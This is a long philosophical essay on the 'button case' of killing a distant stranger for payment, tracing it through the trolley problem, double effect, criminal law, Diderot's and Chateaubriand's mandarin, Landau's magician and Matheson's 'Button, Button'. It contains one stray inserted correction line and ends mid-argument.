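# Killing a distant stranger by pressing a button: responsibility, distance and the intention to kill

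## The button case and the terms used to judge it

The button case is a thought experiment in moral philosophy about killing a stranger for money. A man you do not know brings you a box with a button on it. If you press the button, a distant person you have never met will die and the man will pay you a large sum. If you don't, he takes the box back and nobody is worse off. In a French version from 1802, the victim is in China and you can kill him just by wishing it. The box comes from Richard Matheson's 1970 short story.

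In this report, the presser is the person who must decide whether to press the button, even if she decides not to. The offerer, who is in the room with her, supplies the button and pays the reward.

Hardly anyone defends pressing the button. People still discuss the case because they suspect that some who could never stab a stranger for money might press it. The case also raises the harder question of whether those who press would be less guilty than someone who killed with a knife, or would only feel less guilty.

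### Seven features that come bundled

A person who says that distance makes the killing less bad could have any of several things in mind, because the usual tellings run them together:

1. The victim is far away. This is a matter of mileage and nothing else. The operator of an armed drone can kill from another continent and watch it happen on a screen.
2. The presser neither sees nor hears the victim. That would be just as true of somebody behind the wall of the next room.
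3. The victim is anonymous. One can know the name and history of a person one has never seen, and one can look straight at a stranger.
4. The movement is trivial: a finger travels a few millimetres. It travels about as far on the trigger of a pistol at arm's length, which nobody thinks a lesser sort of killing.
5. The mechanism is hidden. The presser has no idea how a button in her kitchen could kill anyone, and has only the offerer's word that it does.
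6. Nobody will find out, so she need not fear prison or disgrace.
7. She gets paid, and the money is hers to spend on herself.

Reward and secrecy make pressing the button more tempting, because the reward gives the presser a selfish motive and secrecy removes the usual deterrents, but neither justifies pressing it. Distance, invisibility and anonymity could plausibly change what she feels, but whether they change anything else is an open question.

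Unlike the other features of the case, the hidden mechanism bears on what the presser believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused it, but we may doubt that he is to blame. A toddler who found the box and pushed the button would also have caused a death without being to blame for it. The presser does not have this excuse, because the offerer has told her what the button does. She might say afterwards that she never really believed him, but in the plain case we stipulate that she does believe him and that he is telling the truth.

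### How the case differs from the trolley problem

Many readers will have met killing by lever or switch in the trolley problem. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is. We say without hesitation that he should steer towards the one. Foot compared him with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed, which appalls most of us. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the judge with a surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up one healthy visitor for his organs. She also added a bystander who is near the switch when the driver faints. In each case one person dies if the agent acts and five die if he does not. Lillehammer, in *The Trolley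 Problem*, a later collection of essays, explains that the trolley problem proper arises only from comparing such cases. The problem is to explain why one may kill to save the greater number in some of them and not in others. Philosophers still disagree about the answer, and Thomson herself later decided that the bystander may not turn the trolley.

Pressing the button kills someone for private payment and saves nobody, and moral theories that conflict over the tram give the same answer here. Foot's solution to her puzzle was that negative duties, such as the duty not to kill, are in general stricter than positive duties to bring aid. The presser would breach a negative duty only to become richer. Even a desperate need for the money would not justify this on Foot's view, since she denies that one may commit a murder to bring food to one's starving children. Thomson's article contains something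 close to a button case. In one version, her surgeon has poisoned his five patients because they had named him in their wills. She calls this murder without argument and asks only what he may do now that he repents and wants to save them.

In the plain case, the presser keeps the reward for herself and no threat lies behind the offer. Changing either condition would reopen the question of whether she may press. If she meant to give the whole sum to a charity that would save ten lives with it, a strict consequentialist, who judges acts by their results alone, would have some reason to tell her to press. The case would then be Thomson's surgeon case with money in place of organs. If the offerer said he would kill two people himself unless she pressed, the case would raise a worry Foot considers, that a murderer known to keep his promises could make it our duty to kill an innocent person merely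 by threatening something worse.

So the difficulty lies less in whether she may press than in how much blame she would deserve, why the offer tempts at all, and whether a weaker feeling of guilt is evidence of anything. (The red-button and blue-button puzzle that spread online in April 2026 is a different matter: in it, as Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question* records, everyone in the world votes in private, those who press red survive whatever happens, and those who press blue survive only if more than half do the same, which makes it a puzzle about coordination.)

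### Wrongness and culpability

An act is wrong if one ought not to do it. Culpability is the degree to which a person deserves blame for an act or a state of mind. Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, argues that we judge wrongness and culpability by different standards and that culpability comes in degrees. Someone who steals because she is desperate to pay for a sick child's treatment is less blameworthy than someone who steals for fun or to buy video games, though both thefts may be wrong. Similarly, if one person presses the button to get a better car and another to pay for her son's operation, both have wrongfully killed someone, but most of us would think worse of the first. Culpability also differs from bare responsibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* uses "responsibility" to imply only that the act is the person's to answer for.

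Kelly separates act and agent more sharply than some philosophers do. On her reading, Peter Strawson and R. Jay Wallace hold that an excuse works by showing that the agent bore no ill will, which means the wrongdoing was only apparent. Their view leaves little room for someone who plainly does wrong by pressing the button but deserves only part of the usual blame.

This disagreement affects whether distance reduces blame. Suppose the presser feels almost nothing because she cannot see whom she is killing. If her numbness makes it harder for her to act well, it might reduce blame, as Kelly thinks strain or past mistreatment sometimes does. But if blame is a response to how little the victim mattered to the agent, her numbness seems to be the very thing we blame her for.

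### Intention and foresight

An intention is a settled commitment to do something. *Intention* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes it from a strong desire, and it also differs from a fantasy or a prediction. The presser may want the money badly, spend the evening imagining herself pushing the button, and even suspect that she will give in before morning, all without having made up her mind. She intends to press once she has decided to do it, say at nine o'clock. Donald Davidson used the term "pure intending" for intending to do something without yet having taken any step towards it. Some philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe deny that such a state is wholly separate from action, because they think a person who intends to do something is already, however faintly, on the way to doing it. If they are right, the presser who has decided on nine o'clock has in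 a sense already begun to act, even though she has not yet touched the box.

The presser can foresee a result without intending it. Foot, borrowing Jeremy Bentham's terms, distinguishes direct intention, which covers our ends and the means we choose to reach them, from oblique intention, which covers foreseen side effects, the results we expect but do not aim at. Whether the death is a side effect depends on the offer. If the offerer wants a particular man dead and pays on proof of death, the presser needs the death to get her money, so she intends it as a means. If he pays for the press alone and mentions that someone will die as a result, she can say that the death was no part of her plan.

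The person who presses the button might say that she did not aim at the stranger's death, but this would do very little to excuse her. Foot compares merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous with unemployed gravediggers who do the same. The merchants want the income, while the gravediggers want customers for graves. Only the gravediggers aim at the deaths, but Foot counts both groups as murderers, in morality as in law. A case from the literature on intention is an even closer parallel. A man is paid to pump water into the cistern of a house and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires their harm.

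The doctrine of double effect, which has its roots in Catholic moral theology, holds that one may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect that one may not cause as a means, but only for a proportionately grave reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* notes that a doctor could not use the doctrine to defend treating the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. A cash payment is not a grave enough reason to allow a death either.

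The same entry gives a reason to be cautious about the word "intended". Joshua Knobe's research suggests that we are readier to say someone brought about a result intentionally when we disapprove of it. If a man turns a runaway trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower, some of us will want to say that he intended the death. We will not say this of a bystander who turns the trolley to save five people, though both stand in the same relation to the man on the track. The presser resembles the man who spares the wildflower, so people who insist that she must have meant to kill may partly be expressing contempt for her reasons.

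### Killing and letting die

Someone who presses the button kills the stranger. For this to be a case of letting die, the setup would have to change so that a machine is already counting down to the stranger's death, the button would stop it, and the person making the offer pays the other person not to press it.

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (Woollard, 2024) states a principle that most people seem to hold, that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. Woollard quotes Foot's remark that we are not inclined to equate murdering someone for the price of a winter coat with keeping back that money from a donation to Oxfam. James Rachels challenges the principle with a pair of cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* retells. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones comes to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious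 under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels invites us to agree that Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.

One can accept Rachels's verdict on that pair and still think that the distinction between killing and letting die matters elsewhere. Foot takes a similar position. She says that a man may murder his child by starvation as well as by poison, but also that letting people in distant countries starve is different from sending them poisoned food. The person who takes money to let the countdown run seems to me morally similar to Jones.

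(Correction to the last sentence, which came out garbled. It should read: "The person who takes money to let the countdown run is in much the same position as Jones.")

Whether someone kills or lets die also does not depend on how much they move. Thomson points out that if the tram driver fails to turn, he drives into the five and kills them by "just sitting there, doing nothing". So pressing a button can be killing even though it takes only a small movement of a finger.

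### Actus reus and mens rea

Criminal lawyers divide most serious offences into an actus reus, the outward conduct and its results, and a mens rea, the guilty state of mind. In *Smith, Hogan, and Ormerod's Essentials of Criminal Law*, Child and Ormerod define the actus reus of murder in English law as causing the death of another human being, and the mens rea as an intention to kill or to cause serious bodily harm. A person who presses the button, knowing what it does, completes the actus reus when the stranger dies. If she knocked the box off a shelf and the button went down by accident, there would be a death but no mens rea. If she decided to press it but fell asleep first, she would have the mens rea but would not have committed the actus reus.

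Her plea that she only wanted the money is also a weak defence in court. LawTeacher, a study site for law students, explains that intention in the law of murder includes oblique intent, where the defendant foresees the death as virtually certain but does not desire it for its own sake. The mental element of attempted murder is narrower. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that it requires an intent to kill, not just an intent to cause grievous bodily harm. The law recognises few excuses. Kelly lists duress, coercion, some mistakes and a narrowly defined insanity, but not an offer of money.

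### The paid intention

In another variant, the offerer will pay the presser tonight if, at midnight, she intends to push the button tomorrow. She may keep the money whether or not she pushes it. If she can form that intention and then drop it, she becomes rich and nobody dies, so anything wrong in what she has done must lie in having intended to push it.

This paid intention case combines the button case with the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. It seems to have no single standard published version.

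## The mandarin in China: killing by a wish, unseen and unpunished

The oldest stories related to the button case involve secrecy but not distance. In Plato's *Republic*, a young man called Glaucon tells how a shepherd in Lydia took a gold ring from a corpse and found that it made him invisible whenever he turned the setting towards his palm. The shepherd seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took his throne. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man, and says that both men would steal, murder and sleep with whomever they liked. On this theory, people follow the rules because they are too weak to break them safely. They would praise a man who never used the ring, but privately think him a fool. Glaucon does not believe the theory, but he argues for it as strongly as he can because he wants Socrates to defend justice without appealing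 to the good reputation it brings.

The ring, which later writers named after the shepherd's descendant Gyges, removes only the shepherd's risk of being caught. He kills a man he has met, at close quarters. If we suspect that we too might misuse the ring, distance cannot be the reason.

Cicero retold the story of Gyges's ring in *De Officiis*, the book of moral advice he wrote for his son in 44 BC. A wise man with the ring, he says, would think himself no freer to do wrong than he was without it. Some philosophers had objected that no such ring could exist. This exasperated Cicero, who knew that and was asking what they would do if they could escape detection. If they say they would do as they pleased, they confess to a criminal mind. If they say they would hold back, they admit that we should avoid immoral acts because they are immoral. The second inference is a little hasty, because a man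 might hold back out of habit. But the point about hypothetical cases is sound, and it is also a reply to anyone who refuses to consider the button because no such button exists.

Cicero then adds his own case, in which a good man could slip his name into rich men's wills by snapping his fingers, and nobody would ever suspect. Cicero says that the good man would not do it, but that Marcus Crassus would dance in the forum if someone offered him the power. The joke had a real fraud behind it. Crassus and Hortensius, another leading Roman, had accepted shares of a dead man's estate under a will that they suspected was forged. The finger-snap kills nobody, and its victims are the rightful heirs, but the case otherwise closely resembles the button, with its trivial movement, hidden mechanism, secrecy and financial gain.

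Cicero also separates what people would do from what they should do, two questions that later tellings often blur. He thinks very few people would refrain from wrongdoing if they were sure of secrecy and impunity. He concludes from this that good men are scarce, but draws no conclusion about what is permissible. He quotes a country proverb that a good man is one with whom you can safely play at guessing fingers in the dark.

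### Diderot on the blind man and the murderer in China

The element of distance comes from Denis Diderot, the French philosopher and editor of the *Encyclopédie*. The historian Carlo Ginzburg (1994), in *Killing a Chinese Mandarin*, an essay in *Critical Inquiry*, traces the later mandarin story to two passages in Diderot's work.

In the *Letter on the Blind* of 1749, Diderot suspects blind people of being unfeeling, because they can perceive suffering only through cries. A blind man, he reasons, cannot tell a man silently bleeding to death from one who is urinating. But he thinks sighted people are just as unfeeling when the sufferer is far away or very small. He is sure that, were it not for fear of punishment, many people would find it easier to kill a man who looked no larger than a swallow than to butcher an ox with their own hands. *Drones, Distance, and Death*, a chapter on the ethics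 of armed drones, points out that distance matters to Diderot here only because it affects what we can see.

The other passage is a digression that Diderot added to his 1773 dialogue *Conversation of a Father with His Children*. A hatter has nursed his sick wife for eighteen years. When she dies he has no money left, so he keeps her dowry, which by law should go back to her relatives. Diderot's father tells him to return it. The hatter answers that he will go to Geneva, and the father replies that his conscience will follow him there. After he leaves, the company agree that distance in space or time perhaps weakens every feeling, even the consciousness of a crime. A murderer who has escaped to the shores of China can no longer see the corpse he left bleeding beside the Seine. Diderot adds that remorse perhaps comes less from horror of oneself than from fear of other people and of being punished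 if they found out.

These two explanations give different results for a man who poisons his neighbour, knows that nobody suspects anything, and walks past the grave every Sunday. He should feel hardly any remorse if remorse is mostly fear of discovery, but a good deal if it depends on what he sees. The murderer in China is a poor test because he has escaped both the police and the sight of the body. Diderot introduces both explanations with "perhaps" and does not choose between them.

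Diderot favours the view that moral feeling depends on circumstance. In the *Letter* he reports that his blind acquaintance had a strong aversion to theft, both because others could easily rob him without his noticing and because they could easily notice if he robbed them. He also observes that we pity a horse in pain but crush an ant without a thought. Ginzburg says one could conclude from this either that we should be kinder to ants or that we need not worry so much about harming horses and men. The Marquis de Sade drew the second conclusion, and argued that killing a man is no worse than killing any other animal.

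### Smith's little finger

Adam Smith was as pessimistic as Diderot about how much we feel for people far away. In the 1761 edition of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he imagines that an earthquake has swallowed up China. A humane man in Europe hears the news, expresses his sorrow, reflects on how precarious life is, and perhaps works out what the disaster will do to trade. Then he goes back to his business and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger the next day.

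Smith denies that such a man would let a hundred million strangers die to save his finger. Human nature "startles with horror at the thought", he writes, and the world has never produced a villain capable of entertaining it. He then asks what stops us, when our feelings are so selfish. His answer is "reason, principle, conscience", which he also describes as an impartial spectator within us. Benevolence is too weak, since he has just shown how little of it we feel for people so far away. When we are about to act, we see ourselves as someone with no stake in the matter would see us. We recognise that each of us is only one of the multitude, and that anyone who puts his finger before all those lives is a proper object of resentment. Smith adds a less modest motive, the love of what is honourable and of the dignity and superiority of our own characters.

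This is a good reply to Diderot because it accepts everything he says about feeling. The man with the sore finger may feel next to nothing for the Chinese and still refuse to kill them. Secrecy can remove the actual spectators, but Smith's villain deserves resentment even if nobody is in a position to resent him.

Smith's claim is weaker as a prediction about behaviour. He offers no evidence that nobody has ever been so wicked, and he chose figures that favour his claim by weighing one finger against a hundred million people. The button case sets a fortune against one life, and someone who recoiled from Smith's bargain might still consider that one.

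### Chateaubriand's question

François-René de Chateaubriand turned Diderot's example of a murderer into a hypothetical choice in *The Genius of Christianity* (1802), a defence of the faith for a France that had largely abandoned it. He considered whether conscience might be nothing more than fear of punishment. If he could kill a man in China by a wish and inherit his fortune in Europe, he asked himself, with a supernatural certainty that nobody would ever know, would he make the wish?

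Then he tries to talk himself into it. He exaggerates his own poverty. He supposes that the man would die instantly and without pain, that the man has no heir, and that the state would take his property anyway. He imagines that the man is ill and wretched, that death would be a blessing he longs for, and that he has only a moment left to live. But a voice within him still protests so loudly against the bare idea that he cannot doubt the reality of conscience.

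Chateaubriand took this to refute Diderot, but the two were mostly talking about different moments. Diderot asks how a murderer feels about his crime later, in another country, while Chateaubriand imagines himself deciding whether to kill. Both could be right, since someone might recoil from the wish, make it anyway, and notice a month or two later that he hardly thinks about it.

Diderot and Chateaubriand disagree about where the inner voice comes from, and Chateaubriand's experiment proves less than he hoped. A child whose parents have often smacked him for stealing may flinch at an open purse because of those smackings, even when the house is empty and nobody will punish him. Diderot could explain the inner voice the same way. The secrecy in Chateaubriand's version is also incomplete. Nobody on earth would know, but he was a Christian and believed that God would, so his inner voice might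 be fear of God's punishment. Cicero had closed this gap eighteen centuries earlier by stipulating that the deed stays hidden from gods as well as men.

It is also odd that Chateaubriand's conscience protests just as loudly after all those changes. By the end the victim is dying, in misery, and wants to die. Many people who would never kill for money believe that a doctor may help such a patient die. Either his conscience is insensitive to reasons, or it is responding to the one feature he never changes, that he would be killing the man for his fortune. The second reading is more charitable, and it fits the case. The Chinese man may long for death, but he has not asked Chateaubriand to kill him, and Chateaubriand would not be doing it to help him.

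### Rastignac's mandarin and the first button

The victim became a mandarin, a high official of the Chinese empire, in Honoré de Balzac's novel *Père Goriot*. Rastignac, a poor student in Paris, could marry a young woman who would be rich if her brother died, and an acquaintance named Vautrin is ready to have the brother killed. Rastignac meets his friend Bianchon in the Luxembourg Gardens and asks if he remembers the passage where Rousseau asks what the reader would do if he could get rich by killing an old mandarin in China, by will alone, without leaving Paris. Bianchon jokes that he is already on his thirty-third mandarin. When Rastignac asks him to be serious, Bianchon asks whether the mandarin is very old, then says he would not do it.

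Hanotte-Zawiślak's *Le retour du « paradoxe du mandarin » dans la construction de l'arriviste littéraire* quotes the rest of the conversation at length. Rastignac explains that he has two sisters and must find two hundred thousand francs for their dowries within five years. Bianchon answers that he will be content with a small practice in the provinces, that Napoleon could not eat dinner twice, and that happiness feels the same whether it costs a million a year or a hundred louis. Bianchon's refusal is therefore less noble than it sounds, since he spares the mandarin partly because he has no use for the money, a reason that would hardly restrain a man who did. When Bianchon later asks whether they have killed the mandarin, Rastignac replies, "Not yet, but he is at his last gasp." In this novel Rastignac does not agree to the murder, though Vautrin has the brother killed anyway. The brother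 lives in France, so for Rastignac "China" stands for a death that someone else arranges and that he need not watch.

Rousseau wrote no such passage. Hanotte-Zawiślak shows how the error came to be supported by an invented quotation. In a farce at the Palais-Royal theatre in November 1855, a character takes a volume of Rousseau from his pocket and reads aloud that, if one could become the heir of an unknown man in the depths of China by pushing a button, who among us would not push it? The same words head a comic song by Louis Protat, in print by 1857, and the Larousse dictionaries repeated them as Rousseau's. By 1876 readers were complaining that they could not find them in his works. The button is more than a century older than Richard Matheson's box. The invented quotation also implies that everyone would push it, whereas Chateaubriand expected everyone to refuse.

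Later novelists imagined what might happen next. In *The Mandarin* (1880), by the Portuguese writer Eça de Queirós, a clerk in Lisbon kills a mandarin by ringing a bell, inherits his millions, and cannot get rid of his ghost. In Jean Sigaux's French novel *Tuons le mandarin* (1899), the hero sells shares that he knows will be worthless in two days. Only when he learns that he knows the buyer does he pay the money back and leave Paris.

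### Ginzburg on distance and trade

Ginzburg argues that the world had already begun to resemble the story. Aristotle had noted that we pity people who are near us and like us, and that sufferings ten thousand years away leave us more or less unmoved. He could not have imagined a worldwide economy, in which people make money from the distress of others they will never meet. David Hume, writing on distance in the eighteenth century, mentions that a West India merchant takes an interest in what happens in Jamaica, but Ginzburg remarks that Hume does not discuss the moral side of this. Balzac raises it in *Modeste Mignon*, where a poet points out that the English are killing thousands of men in India at that moment, yet his listener has had his morning coffee. In such a world, Ginzburg says, indifference is already a form of complicity. He adds that aircraft and missiles have proved Diderot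 right about the man the size of a swallow, and that bureaucracies can put people at a distance by turning them into numbers.

Trade is only partly comparable to the wish. A shareholder seldom knows that any particular person will die, and the deaths have many causes and might have happened without her. In Chateaubriand's example, the wish is certain to kill one person, who dies only because of it.

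The historical evidence for the effect of distance is also mixed. Ginzburg mentions Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who took part in the Hiroshima mission and suffered remorse, though he had been far above his victims. He also cites Christopher Browning's study of a German police battalion that murdered Jews in Poland. These men killed in person, and some of them were troubled when they came across Jews they had known before the war. Acquaintance made the difference, since all the victims were equally close. Psychologists have since tried to measure such effects separately. None of this evidence shows whether distance affects what one should do. *Drones, Distance, and Death* reports the philosopher Frances Kamm's view that distance sometimes matters to our duties to give aid but not to our duties not to harm.

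### Landau's magician

Iddo Landau gives the fullest modern version in *To Kill a Mandarin* (2005). A magician offers you whatever you most want, so you may wake up tomorrow young, rich, beautiful or much more intelligent. In return, as you lie in bed tonight with your eyes closed, you must inwardly consent to the death of a stranger far away.

Landau then removes, one after another, the reasons that people might give for refusing:

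- The victim belongs to a nation that you have nothing for or against, and you have never met anyone from it.
- He has no family and no friends, his colleagues do not much like him, and the world will soon forget him.
- He has no special talent. His work is dull, and plenty of other people are looking for a job like his.
- He is not very happy and sometimes thinks of suicide.
- He will feel no fear and no pain. A doctor will put the death down to something like heart failure, so there will be no panic.
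- Nobody will ever connect you with it. If you confessed to a psychologist, she would think you were describing a fantasy.

He also restricts the reward to a selfish benefit that could never justify killing an innocent person. This rules out asking for your own life, the life of someone you love, or an end to war or hunger.

Saying the inward "yes" is killing, even though nothing moves except a thought. As with pressing the button, you know what it will cause, you choose when to do it, and a man dies because you did. Deciding at dinner to say yes at bedtime would be only an intention, like the state of mind that earns the money in the paid intention case, and neither kills anybody. Chateaubriand's version is less simple because wishes can arise uninvited, and a death caused by such a wish would be more like the accident in which the box falls off its shelf. He avoids this difficulty by asking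 whether he would consent to form the wish.

Landau asks what you would do because he thinks it is clear what you should do. No respectable moral theory, he says, would let you kill for such a reward. But the details of his case make this less clear. A utilitarian who counts only happiness will say that murder is wrong because of the victim's lost years, his family's grief and everyone else's alarm. Landau has removed the grief and the alarm, and has made the lost years rather gloomy. If the magician's gift brought you forty years of delight, saying yes might increase total happiness. Most of us would take that as a reason to distrust the utilitarian's calculation. We can say that the man's life is his own and that you have no right to trade it, and none of Landau's details weakens that objection.

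### The show of hands

Landau believes many people would kill the stranger, and that those who refused would find it much harder than they had expected. He has put the case to rather large audiences on three continents. Each time, he reports, the vast majority admitted they would either kill the stranger or have severe difficulty refraining. Only a few raised their hands when he asked who was sure they would refuse, or would find it easy.

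Landau concedes that he has no reliable statistics. His majority also combines people who would kill with people who would be tempted but refuse, so it could consist entirely of the second group. Some people may keep their hands down only because they do not want to look smug in front of their neighbours. The vote is public, although the case depends on secrecy, an inconsistency Landau admits. Shame might lead some people to hide a yes, while others may say yes because it is the more interesting answer and has no consequences for them. The audience has also just heard a speaker describe the temptation with great skill, which may influence their answers.

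There is also no magician. Landau replies that in morally testing situations we mostly behave no better than we predicted, and sometimes a little worse. He may be right, but he cites no study for this, and people who report being tempted have not predicted that they would commit murder.

Landau has a better reply to those who say that we already learn from the newspapers how wicked people are. He says that we learn there only about other people, while the experiment is about oneself. For the same reason, he thinks that Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* is no substitute for it. Raskolnikov, the murderer in that novel, cannot be certain of escaping, has a theory that exceptional men stand above ordinary morality, and is a strange and disturbed young man from whom readers can keep their distance. Landau tells his readers to try the experiment tonight. Cicero might have objected, since he held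 that people who weigh a course they know to be criminal are guilty just for deliberating, even if they never act. But he also insisted that we answer the question about the ring, so presumably he saw a difference between asking what one would do with a ring and wondering whether to use it.

### Authenticity

Landau uses his conclusion to criticize existentialism. Writers such as Kierkegaard, Heidegger and Sartre admired the authentic individual, who acts from his own choice and not from fear of what people will say. Landau grants that the experiment supports their views that we deceive ourselves about how good we are and that we are governed by how others see us more than we like to admit. But if fear of others is what keeps us from killing the stranger, people who overcame that fear would kill him, so it is unclear that anyone should urge them to overcome it. Landau writes that ordinary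 people, himself included, "need to be well supervised".

The practical warning holds even if far fewer people would say yes than the vast majority he claims. If even one person in fifty would agree to kill when nobody could find out, it is good that killings can usually be discovered. Glaucon's theory of why we have laws is much the same.

The argument against authenticity is less secure. It assumes that a person who has stopped fearing others is acting authentically, but existentialists require more. Sartre's authentic man also accepts his choice as his own. Someone who murmurs yes in the dark, counting on it to seem like a dream by breakfast, is closer to what Sartre called bad faith. Still, a man could kill the stranger and fully own up to it, and critics have long complained that authenticity alone does not rule this out.

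The temptation also depends on what the magician offers. Landau's list includes wealth, fame, beauty, thinness and a more prestigious job, and people want most of these at least partly for how others will see them. Someone who had stopped caring what others thought would be less tempted, though he might still be tempted by youth or health.

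## Matheson's box: what the person who presses knows and intends

Chateaubriand argued with himself about killing a man in China. In Richard Matheson's story "Button, Button", which *Playboy* published in June 1970, a married couple argue over the same kind of decision, and much of the story consists of excuses that the wife tries out on her husband. Matheson said the idea came from his own wife, whose college professor had once put a similar question to a class.

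### The story, the episode and the film

In Matheson's story, reprinted in the collection *Button, Button* (2008), Norma Lewis finds a carton by the door of her New York apartment. Inside is a small wooden box with a push-button under a locked glass dome. A polite man called Mr. Steward later brings the key and tells Norma and her husband Arthur that if they push the button, someone they don't know will die somewhere in the world and they will receive $50,000. Arthur throws him out and tears up his card. The next day Norma tapes the card together and telephones Steward. She tells him that she certainly does not want the box back, but it is at her door that evening.

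Norma suggests that the whole thing is psychological research or an eccentric millionaire's game. She asks Arthur whether it would be so bad if the victim were some old Chinese peasant ten thousand miles away. Arthur asks about a baby boy in Pennsylvania. When he says it is murder whoever dies, she reminds him, twice, of the $50,000. After breakfast the next day, alone in the apartment, she unlocks the dome and presses the button, thinking angrily that she is doing it "for us".

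In *Button, Button, who's got which button?*, the science-fiction writer Scott Edelman (2008) compares the story's ending with that of the television version. In the story, Arthur dies when he is accidentally pushed in front of a train, and the $50,000 turns out to be his insurance. When Norma protests that the victim was supposed to be someone she did not know, Mr. Steward asks whether she really thinks she knew her husband.

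The 1986 *Twilight Zone* episode raises the reward to $200,000 and makes the couple poor. They open the box and find nothing inside that a button could operate. Arthur throws the box away, but Norma fetches it from the dumpster and eventually presses the button. Both survive. Mr. Steward brings the cash, collects the box and says that he will offer it on the same terms to "someone whom you don't know". Edelman takes this to mean that the next person to press will kill them. Matheson wrote the script, but disliked the new ending so much that he used a pseudonym.

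In *The Box*, Richard Kelly's 2009 film, the reward is a million dollars. Norma, a teacher who has just lost the discount on her son's school fees, presses the button on impulse. Steward works for unearthly employers who use the boxes to decide whether humanity deserves to survive. Later the couple's son goes deaf and blind, and Steward gives them a last choice. They can keep the money and live with the boy as he is, or Arthur can shoot Norma and the boy will recover. They agree that Arthur should shoot her. Meanwhile, another couple presses their own button, and the film implies that Norma is the stranger they kill.

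Edelman attributes the rise in the offer from $50,000 to $200,000 to inflation, but American prices rose less than threefold between 1970 and 1986, so Steward's offer to the television couple was worth more in real terms. That couple also needed the money more.

### Is the death part of her plan?

If Chateaubriand had made his wish, he would have intended the death as a means to his inheritance. Norma seems to be in a different position, because Mr. Steward pays her to push the button. If the machinery failed and the stranger lived, Chateaubriand would have no inheritance and would have to wish again, but Norma could keep her money and be glad that nobody was hurt.

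The terms of Mr. Steward's offer to Norma are a little ambiguous. He mentions the push, then the death, and then says that she will receive the money "in return for which". If he means in return for the death, Norma is a contract killer who is paid only if the victim dies, and she intends the death as plainly as Chateaubriand would have.

What a person intends depends on her plan, and Norma's plan did not include an insurance policy. The twist in the story seems to settle the matter against her, since the money comes through the death, but she was wrong about how it would reach her. If she had guessed that it would come from her husband's insurance, she would have been killing him for it. Her protest to Mr. Steward amounts to a complaint that he broke their agreement. It would not help her in court, because a person who means to kill one stranger and kills somebody else by mistake is still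 a murderer.

Suppose we read the offer in the way that suits Norma best, so that the death is only a foreseen side effect. The doctrine of double effect is the obvious place to look for a defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that one may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that one intends to save one's own life and uses no more violence than necessary. In 1949 Joseph Mangan set out four conditions that an act with a good and a bad effect must meet:

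1. The act, considered in itself, is good or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The agent has a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The usual illustration compares a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, with a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians nearby will die. Supporters of the doctrine condemn the terror bomber, who needs the civilians dead, but think the tactical bomber may sometimes go ahead.

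Chateaubriand's wish would fail the second and third conditions. Norma can argue that she meets both, since she wants only the money and, as far as she knows, the death does not produce it. She can perhaps meet the first too, if we describe her act as moving a finger. But she has to meet all four, and she fails the fourth because a trip to Europe, a cottage, and nicer furniture and clothes do not outweigh a human life. The television couple's poverty and the film couple's school fees are better reasons for wanting money, but they come nowhere near justifying killing someone.

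The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a requirement that Michael Walzer added when he wrote about war. People who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. A pilot might have to fly lower and expose himself to enemy fire. Norma could prevent the harm entirely by giving up the $50,000, and nobody else would be worse off.

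When Arthur starts to ask what the amount has to do with it, Norma interrupts him with the amount. A larger sum would not justify pressing the button, even though the fourth condition weighs a good against a harm. The stranger would get none of the money, and even a billion dollars would only give Norma more of the same kind of reason she already has.

Philosophers also disagree about where a means ends and a side effect begins, which they call the problem of closeness. Chateaubriand could say that he needed only a death certificate and would have been happy for the man to live on under another name. If we accept this, even he did not intend the death. Most of us will not accept it, but there is no agreed explanation of why. Warren Quinn tried to avoid the difficulty by asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to get what he wants. By this test, Chateaubriand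 would be using the man in China, because he is after the man's estate, but Norma would not be using her victim.

Quinn thought that harming people by using them needs more justification than harming them incidentally, so on his view Norma's act needs slightly less justification than Chateaubriand's, though it is still far from justified. It is also not obvious that she deserves less blame, since the man who covets an estate at least has to think about its owner, while Norma agrees to kill somebody who figures in her plans only as the person who will be harmed.

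### Doubt and recklessness

Norma's doubts about whether the button works give her a better excuse. In Matheson's story, she shudders as she presses it, wonders whether it is happening and feels a chill of horror. A moment later she tells herself that it is ridiculous to get so worked up over nothing. She does not quite believe Mr. Steward, but she believes him enough to be frightened. The television Norma has more reason for doubt because she has seen that the box is empty.

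Many American states have drawn on the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under its standard definition, in section 2.02, a person causes a result knowingly if she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it. She causes it recklessly if she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of it, and doing so deviates grossly from what a law-abiding person would do in her situation. She is negligent if she should have noticed the risk but did not. Under the Code, knowingly killing someone is murder. Recklessly killing someone is normally manslaughter, but it is murder if the recklessness shows extreme indifference to the value of human life.

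The Code sets no minimum size for a substantial risk, because whether a risk is substantial depends partly on why the person is taking it. Suppose Mr. Steward puts $50,000 in cash on the table and tells Norma she may keep it if she presses the button, whether or not anyone dies.

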